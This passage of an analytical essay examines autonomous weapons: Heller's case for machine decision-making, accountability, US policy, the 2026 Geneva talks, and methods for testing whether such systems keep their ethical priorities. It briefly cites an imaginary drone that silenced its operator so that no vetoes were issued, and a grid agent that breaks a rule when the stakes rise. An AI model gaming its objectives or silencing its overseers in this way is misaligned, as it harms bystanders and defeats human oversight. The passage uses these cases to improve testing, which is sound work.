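*The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* is the most thorough challenge to the idea that only humans should make these decisions. Heller, a professor of international law, argues that nearly every critique compares machines with an imaginary soldier who sees accurately, reasons well, controls anger and fear, and reliably acts on their decisions. He cites decades of psychological research showing that biases, negative emotions and physical limits distort real people's decisions, especially in danger.

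Heller first addresses the moral objections, which would count against autonomous weapons even if they produced better results than soldiers. Critics say that killing requires a killer who has a moral sense, suffers for it and risks something, and that being killed by a machine takes away the victim's dignity. Heller replies that describing a machine as deciding to kill treats it as a person. The machine follows rules that people gave it, so the decision to kill was made by whoever chose which kinds of people and objects it would attack. He extends this to systems whose exact behaviour nobody foresaw, because people also built the process that produces the behaviour. He adds that critics exaggerate how much soldiers think about the consequences of killing or risk themselves for others, and picture face-to-face war, which is now uncommon.

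He then argues that complying with the law requires much less human understanding than critics assume, and that where it does require understanding, human flaws undermine the claim that soldiers would do better. He considers compassion irrelevant to legal compliance. Compassion can also lead to bad outcomes, and he thinks stress and anger do more harm than compassion does good. He concludes that as sensors and AI improve, autonomous weapons will eventually comply with the law better than soldiers ever have.

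The objection Heller finds most persuasive is that democracies may find it easier to go to war if machines reduce casualties, including civilian ones. But he notes that most weapons of the past century have had the same effect, so this is more an objection to modern warfare than to autonomy.

Heller's argument is a strong answer to anyone who rejects machines merely because they make mistakes. Defenders of human judgement can accept that people make mistakes too. *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) argues for human judgement and opens with Ramos's Ranger platoon in a 27-hour firefight in Afghanistan. But evidence of soldiers' bad decisions does not show that machines decide well. Heller's conclusion also depends on a forecast, and a fair comparison would need error rates for soldiers and machines in similar situations.

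Drones may also be more likely than soldiers to all make the same mistake. If one soldier misreads a raised arm as a threat, another nearby may read it correctly, but a thousand drones with the same policy could all misread it. Heller could answer that soldiers share many biases too, so their mistakes are not independent either. Developers can at least correct a policy across the whole fleet once someone notices the fault.

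His point about who decides is right but incomplete. A developer who sets the penalty at 1 point has, in effect, chosen to strike the bus stop. But the developer knew nothing about the bus stop, and proportionality depends on what an attacker expects from a particular attack. A human decision made in advance can answer the charge that no human decided, but it does not show that anyone considered the people queuing at the bus stop.

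If civilian harm and military advantage have no common scale, neither a soldier nor a machine can calculate the right trade-off, even if the machine avoids mistakes that soldiers make out of fear. Someone has to make a choice that the facts don't settle, and critics can reasonably ask that a person be accountable for it.

### Who answers for an attack?

The person who decides the trade-off is sometimes easy to identify. In *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) describes an attack about two years earlier in which ten autonomous drones killed at least two soldiers near Bakhmut, in Ukraine. A Ukrainian drone maker explained that "we just launch it and we know everything will be dead" in the chosen area. Castellanos-Jankiewicz presents the attack as proof that laws written for human decisions do not fit such weapons. But if the drone maker's description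 is accurate, whoever chose the area knew that the drones would spare nobody in it, and so accepted responsibility for a very simple trade-off.

Responsibility is harder to assign in the bus stop case. The designer chose the penalty without knowing about the queue. The legal adviser approved a system that had behaved well in tests. The commander set a lawful target, an area and a time limit, and the operator launched the weapon before the truck had stopped. Criminal liability usually depends on what a person knew or intended, and none of the four knew that the system would strike beside five bystanders. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) warns that autonomous weapons could erode accountability for violations in this way.

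Heller thinks critics greatly overstate such gaps and sees no significant difference in criminal responsibility between soldiers and autonomous weapons. One reason to agree is that a soldier who makes an honest mistake has often committed no crime either. An adjustable setting might even make responsibility clearer. If the log shows that a commander halved the penalty an hour before the strike, investigators have clearer evidence of a choice than a soldier's memory would usually provide. The log helps much less if nobody changed the setting and the designer's original number was wrong.

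Campaigners want meaningful human control over each use of force. Heller prefers "meaningful human certification", a term that suggests the main human judgement would come before the weapon is used. Certification works best when the weights are known in advance, because certifiers have only one policy to approve. If a commander can adjust the weights, certifiers would have to approve every setting the commander could choose, including the most reckless.

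Human approval during an attack can also mean little. The US military used Anthropic's AI to help find and destroy nearly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its war with Iran, according to a Washington Post report cited in Fakti's *US, Russia soften global rules on AI weapons*. One person approving those targets in turn would have had about 86 seconds for each. Many people presumably shared the work, but the pace shows why anyone required to approve targets also needs enough time and information to refuse them.

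### American policy on human judgement

The main American rule, the 2023 directive, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't specify which level is appropriate or require a person to approve each attack. A commander's choice of mission weights could meet this standard, and so could a careful decision to launch a weapon whose weights are fixed.

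The June memorandum gave the Pentagon until early September to update the directive and ordered annual reviews after that. In a letter that month, Senator Gallego (2026) asked the defense secretary how he would manage the risks if a revision sped up fielding, shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise human judgement. The deadline appears to have passed without a new public text. Officials were still revising the directive in late September, according to Adevărul's *SUA și Rusia au slăbit regulile privind controlul armelor autonome*, which also draws on the Washington Post.

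Other documents point towards more autonomy. In April 2026, the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine without publishing it. Bloomberg reviewed a copy and found that it anticipates "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and that future wars "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". The doctrine also warns against relying on AI without human oversight and keeps commanders responsible for following the law of war. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. This may be compatible with the doctrine, since the official was describing current systems and the doctrine looks ahead.

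In *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*, the U.S. Congress requires the defense secretary to give notice of waivers under the directive. Legislators can therefore learn about exceptions, but the notice gives them no say in how a particular weapon trades harm against advantage.

Much of the choice then falls to the teams that write requirements, and they have little guidance. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, questioned officials working on ten military AI projects, including weapons. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that officials on four of them said their project's requirements were not aligned with the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI. Those principles come from a memo and are not binding instructions. The office that helps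 teams apply them had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). The sample was small, at ten of more than 300 projects, and some were at an early stage, but officials said that access to more expertise would help.

### The Geneva conference

International rules could take some of these choices away from designers and commanders. In early September 2026, government experts in Geneva were finishing a draft of elements for such rules. According to a Washington Post report relayed by Fakti, American and Russian diplomats edited the draft for about 15 hours in a closed session. They removed requirements that autonomous weapons operate predictably and reliably, that users take ethical considerations into account, and that a person check certain AI-identified targets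 before a strike.

The draft went to the review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties, which ended on 21 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed starting negotiations on rules to prevent or limit killing without human control or accountability, as described in CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The convention works by consensus, so a single country can block an agreement. According to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, most countries supported a binding agreement, but the United States and Russia opposed one. Some delegations objected even to the word "negotiate".

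The conference agreed instead to "elaborate" an instrument by 2028. It did not commit to binding rules. Government experts will recommend the instrument's legal form, which could be a binding protocol, Anews reported. The International Committee of the Red Cross called the outcome a missed opportunity. It noted that 163 states had backed negotiations in a UN General Assembly committee the month before.

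The Red Cross wants a ban on autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target people, and restrictions on the rest. Under such a ban, commanders could not choose weights for attacking people, because the weapon could not target people. The fuel truck would remain a possible target, and someone would still have to decide how much the people at the bus stop count. For now, existing humanitarian law applies to that decision, and each state determines who makes it.

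## How can anyone check that the priorities hold?

People who rank civilian protection above speed need to know whether the finished system does too. The reward function is weak evidence, because training can stop short of the best policy or produce one that scores well in a way nobody intended. Tests where the system's objectives conflict are better evidence, because they show which one it puts first.

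### A test on an abstract task

Imagine a software agent that carries parcels across a grid. One square is off limits, and the rule against entering it is supposed to outrank the delivery. At the start of each trial, the agent receives a number representing the delivery's value.

Testers write down the ranking, and what counts as a violation, before they see any results. They then build grids where the two aims conflict, because an agent that ignores the rule appears to follow it if its shortest path never touches the forbidden square. In 900 of the 1,000 grids, the agent can go around the square. In the other 100, every path to the goal crosses it, so the agent should give up the delivery.

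The testers compare two agents that always find their highest-scoring option. One loses 200 points for entering the square, and the other can't enter it because developers have removed that move. The testers run both agents on all the grids with deliveries worth 100 points, then run them again with deliveries worth 300 and change nothing else.

| Value of a delivery | Agent | Deliveries | Violations | Average total score |
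|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Penalty of 200 | 900 | 0 | 90 |
| 100 | Move removed | 900 | 0 | 90 |
| 300 | Penalty of 200 | 1,000 | 100 | 280 |
| 300 | Move removed | 900 | 0 | 270 |

At the lower value, the results don't distinguish the agents. At the higher value, the agent with the penalty breaks the rule whenever there is no detour. It also gets the better total, so a tester who looked only at the total would choose the wrong agent.

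Testers should also sort violations by situation. The overall rate of 10% doesn't show that this agent broke the rule in every grid without a detour and in none of the others. When harm varies in degree, testers should report the worst trials alongside the average, because an average of 0.05 bystanders harmed per mission could mean one person in every twentieth mission or 50 people in one mission out of a thousand.

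Raising the stakes to 300 would not expose an agent with a penalty of 10,000. Testers can keep raising the stakes, but they can't try every value. If they can inspect the software, they can check directly whether the developers removed the move.

### How many clean trials are enough?

An agent that breaks no rules in n trials may still have a violation rate, p, above zero. If the trials are independent, the chance of n clean ones in a row is:

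(1 − p)ⁿ

The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of happening. Setting the expression to 0.05 and solving for a small p gives:

p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 100 clean trials, the violation rate could still be about 3%. Supporting a claim that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials with no violations, or about 47,000 with one. Even at 1 in 10,000, a fleet that faced the same choice 50,000 times would break the rule about five times.

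If each trial is a ten-minute mission, 30,000 of them take 5,000 hours, so nearly all would have to be simulated, and simulated trials may not be independent. If the 30,000 trials consist of 300 scenes with 100 small variations each, and the agent treats the variations alike, the testers learn about as much as they would from 300 trials, and the bound is 1%.

The bound also applies only to situations like those in the test, in roughly the same proportions. If every simulated soldier surrendered by raising both hands, trials without failures give very little evidence of how the system would treat a wounded man lying face down.

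*Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* similarly notes that a rifle may almost never jam in a laboratory but jam often in a sandy desert. A missile that homes in on the strongest radio source can work perfectly and still hit a civilian transmitter if someone launches it in an area that has one. The article concludes that a weapon is reliable only for a particular task and a particular user. On that view, the user needs testing too. West Point cadets have tried software that gives an ethical score to their decisions about delegating tasks to autonomous weapons, according to DVIDS's *Cadets work with software using Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026).

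### DARPA's ASIMOV programme

The most ambitious public attempt to build such tests is DARPA's ASIMOV program. The call for proposals, *Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values (ASIMOV) Program* (2024), outlines a two-phase, 24-month effort to measure how ethically difficult a use case is and how ready an autonomous weapon is to handle it.

In December 2024, DARPA (2024) announced seven contracts, with CoVar, Kitware, Lockheed Martin, RTX, Saab, Systems & Technology Research and the University of New South Wales. The contracts are for tests, not weapons. The programme manager, T. J. Klausutis, said, "We don't know if what we're trying to do is even possible".

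DARPA wanted the score to be a list of readiness levels, one for each of the Pentagon's AI principles (responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable). It also asked for "test ports" that expose a system's intermediate reasoning as well as its decisions. These matter because a drone that holds fire near a bus stop may have recognised the people there or lost sight of the truck.

DARPA set targets for the tests themselves. By the end of the second phase, a benchmark should be able to evaluate 95% of cases and return the correct level in 95% of trials. But DARPA's worked example of the second target counts how often similar cases get the *same* level, which is easier to achieve because a benchmark could give the same wrong level every time. Checking that a level is correct would require reference answers for ethical difficulty, and the only ones available are the judgements of experts,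 who disagree.

In *Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Arkin, Wagner and colleagues describe a method that academics and Lockheed Martin engineers developed with DARPA funding. Arkin had earlier designed the ethical governor. The method starts with the claim that a weapon acts ethically and splits it into smaller and smaller claims until testers can check each one against something they can observe.

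Testers assess three things:

- Ethical difficulty belongs to the use case, and they score it before any simulation.
- Ethical capability belongs to the weapon. They score it in advance too, from records such as its design and earlier tests.
- Ethical activity is what the weapon does across many simulated variations of the mission.

In the paper's example, a drone is allowed to attack enemy forces inside a set zone. It finds a convoy there, with a hospital to the west, an apartment building to the north and a parked taxi to the south.

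For each principle, the weapon gets a whole number and sometimes a letter. A 0 means the proposed use is illegal, a 1 means it meets the legal minimum as a military lawyer defines it, and higher numbers mean it improves on that minimum. Letters record ethical abilities beyond what the law requires, such as an A for deliberately trying to reduce civilian harm further. No letter can turn a 0 into a 1, so ethical abilities can't make up for an illegal use.

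The paper reports no test results and gives no formula for combining difficulty, capability and activity, so it is unclear what number a weapon would get if it acted lawfully in 999 variations out of 1,000.

Arkin and colleagues describe proportionality as using no more force than the military objective needs, whereas the legal test compares civilian harm with military advantage. A benchmark that followed their wording would pass an attack that kills four civilians to destroy an empty lorry, as long as no smaller missile could have destroyed the lorry.

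### What the published tests found

The clearest results so far come from *REBAR* (Diller, Barnes and colleagues, 2026). DARPA funded the paper, several of its authors work for Kitware, and it uses the same five principles and readiness levels as ASIMOV, though it doesn't name ASIMOV. The team broke the principles down into 135 observable behaviours, then tested a simulated quadcopter that searches an area for military targets and reports them.

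Across 215 configurations, the quadcopter was good at recognising people and vehicles, and it usually accomplished its mission. But it was bad at refraining from marking targets near civilian bystanders, even in scenes rated low in difficulty. Diller and colleagues concluded that nobody should deploy it where civilians are likely to be present.

Anyone judging by mission score alone would have recommended the quadcopter, so the test is good evidence for reporting each objective separately. It covered only one simple search program, so it isn't evidence about multi-objective training. Even 215 independent trials without a violation would only have supported a violation rate below about 1.4%.

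DARPA's *ASIMOV* page lists no results, and as of late 2026 there appear to be no public figures on how well the teams met the programme's targets.

### Can ethical difficulty be a number?

REBAR rates difficulty from 0 to 100. In its example of recognising vehicles, the factors are the time of day, rain, fog and the drone's altitude, and the overall rating is that of the easiest factor. Diller and colleagues chose this rule so that a success never earns more credit than it deserves. But a scene at noon in the thickest fog and heaviest rain would rate only 10, so a failure there would look like a failure on an easy test.

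All four factors affect how well the drone can see. In the fuel truck case, five people in plain view on a clear day would be easy to detect, and the hard part would be deciding whether to strike. DARPA had said it wanted to measure how weapons reason about ethical situations, not how well they detect objects. REBAR varies the number of civilians and how close they are, so its ratings could cover more than visibility, but someone would still have to decide how many points of difficulty a bystander adds.

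Combining scores creates another problem, because a system can score higher by failing a check. REBAR gives each behaviour a score for the difficulty it was tested at and a confidence value for how often the system succeeded. In a worked example, a system passes three checks with difficulties of 30, 80 and 50, and its overall score is the lowest of these, 30. On a second run it fails the easiest check, REBAR drops that check from the calculation, and the overall score rises to 50. The system averages 40 over the two runs, compared with the 30 it would have averaged by passing every check both times.

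The confidence value does fall, from 100% to 83%. Diller and colleagues chose this design because it tracks successes and failures separately, but it works only if people read both numbers. Averaging the confidence values over several behaviours could hide a failure again. If a drone succeeded 95% of the time on four behaviours and 20% of the time on sparing bystanders, its average would still be 80%.

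Akay, Tolley and Abbass (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command*, try to calculate the weights automatically. They work at the University of New South Wales, which has one of the ASIMOV contracts, and the Pentagon partly funded the paper. Their invented example has two scenarios in which a commander might use an autonomous weapon. One scores 15 for protecting friendly forces and 4 for proportionality, and the other scores 8 and 10. Three weighting methods give these results:

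| Weight on force protection | Weight on proportionality | First scenario | Second scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.54 | 0.46 | 9.94 | 8.92 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 9.50 | 9.00 |
| 0.07 | 0.93 | 4.77 | 9.86 |

The ranking flips when the weight on force protection drops below about 0.46. Where the weapon looks more suitable therefore depends on the choice of formula, even when the weapon and the scenarios stay the same.

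The weights depend on how much each score varies between simulated situations, not on its moral importance. Akay and colleagues say that casualties should count for less if they are high in every scenario. That is reasonable for choosing between options that would all kill the same number of people, but it can't show whether any of the options is acceptable. In the last row, the weights reflect how far the simulation differed from an expert's expectations. Force protection gets only 0.07 because its simulated result was close to what the expert expected.

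Akay and colleagues leave it to people to design the measures and make the final choice of a course of action. They also suggest that an autonomous system could use the method by itself to decide whether to fire, which would remove the safeguard of having a person make the final choice.

A difficulty rating seems harmless if testers use it only to choose scenes and sort the results, and count violations separately at each level. It recreates the single-number problem if success in a hard scene can make up for a violation in an easy one. But no commander will read 135 separate scores before a mission, so DARPA's second phase asks teams to use as few measurements as possible. A short report could still list each prohibition separately and combine only the other scores. DARPA's five principles don't guarantee this separation, because sparing bystanders is only one of the many behaviours that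 underlie them.

### Legal review under Article 36

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I also requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The state reviews its own weapon, and the article doesn't prescribe a method or require the state to publish the result.

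When reviewers assess a rifle, they mostly ask what its bullets do to a body and whether a soldier can aim it accurately. The soldier has to tell combatants from civilians. In an autonomous weapon, software does part of that work, so reviewers need evidence of how the software behaves. Tests like the one on the grid can provide some of that evidence.

Hartridge and Walker-Munro argue that the real challenge with autonomous weapons is ensuring they attack only the right people and objects. They link the difficulty of specifying goals to testing and to states' duty to respect and ensure respect for humanitarian and human rights law.

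For an Article 36 review, their argument means that a document stating the weapon's goals doesn't establish what the weapon will do. Good test results may not establish it either if the test uses the same proxy as the reward. For example, a reviewer who counted only ignored vetoes would have passed the imaginary drone that silenced its operator, because a silenced operator can't issue vetoes. Reviewers therefore need measures that the developers didn't use in training, preferably designed by people outside the development team.

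A state could reply that Article 36 has never required proof that a weapon can't fail. Reviewers normally consider the weapon's expected use, and soldiers often make mistakes with lawful weapons. But a system with a badly specified goal, unlike a jammed rifle, can be working exactly as its developers trained it. If it predictably attacks protected people in some kind of situation, the reviewer has found a circumstance in which the law prohibits its use, and the state would have to change the system or keep it out of those situations.

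### When the system changes after the review

A review before deployment covers the system as it was when it was reviewed. If the system keeps learning in the field, its policy a month later may be one that nobody has tested. The same problem can arise without learning if the weights on its objectives can be adjusted after the review.

The simplest solution is for developers to freeze the policy before deployment and treat every retrained version as a new weapon, or at least as one that needs another review. The American directive can already require another review after a substantial change. But trials of the old version without a failure don't count towards the bound on the new version's failure rate. If new versions came weekly, as with Helsing's Centaur agent, reviewers would need 30,000 new trials without a failure each week to keep supporting a rate below 1 in 10,000.

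Reviewers can test adjustable weights across the whole permitted range instead of at one setting. Supporting that rate at each of ten settings would take about 300,000 clean trials in total. Testing only the two extremes would take fewer trials, but it is enough only if nothing worse happens in between. Developers can avoid much of this work by putting the prohibitions in a separate component, such as Arkin's governor, that neither learning nor the commander's settings can alter. Reviewers could then examine that component thoroughly once, though they would still have to retest any part it relies on that changes, such as the software that recognises surrender.

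Another way to check is to keep testing after deployment. A bill in the U.S. Senate (2026), which has not become law, would require routine testing of military AI throughout its life cycle. It would also require that operators have a way to shut down deployed systems that behave illegally or in unintended ways. The duty to ensure respect for humanitarian law also supports continued testing, because that duty continues after the review is finished.

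Records from the field can't replace those tests, because rare violations take a long time to show up. If an update raised a system's violation rate from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, there would still be a 37% chance of seeing no violations in the next 1,000 missions. That assumes someone notices every violation, which is unlikely in a war.
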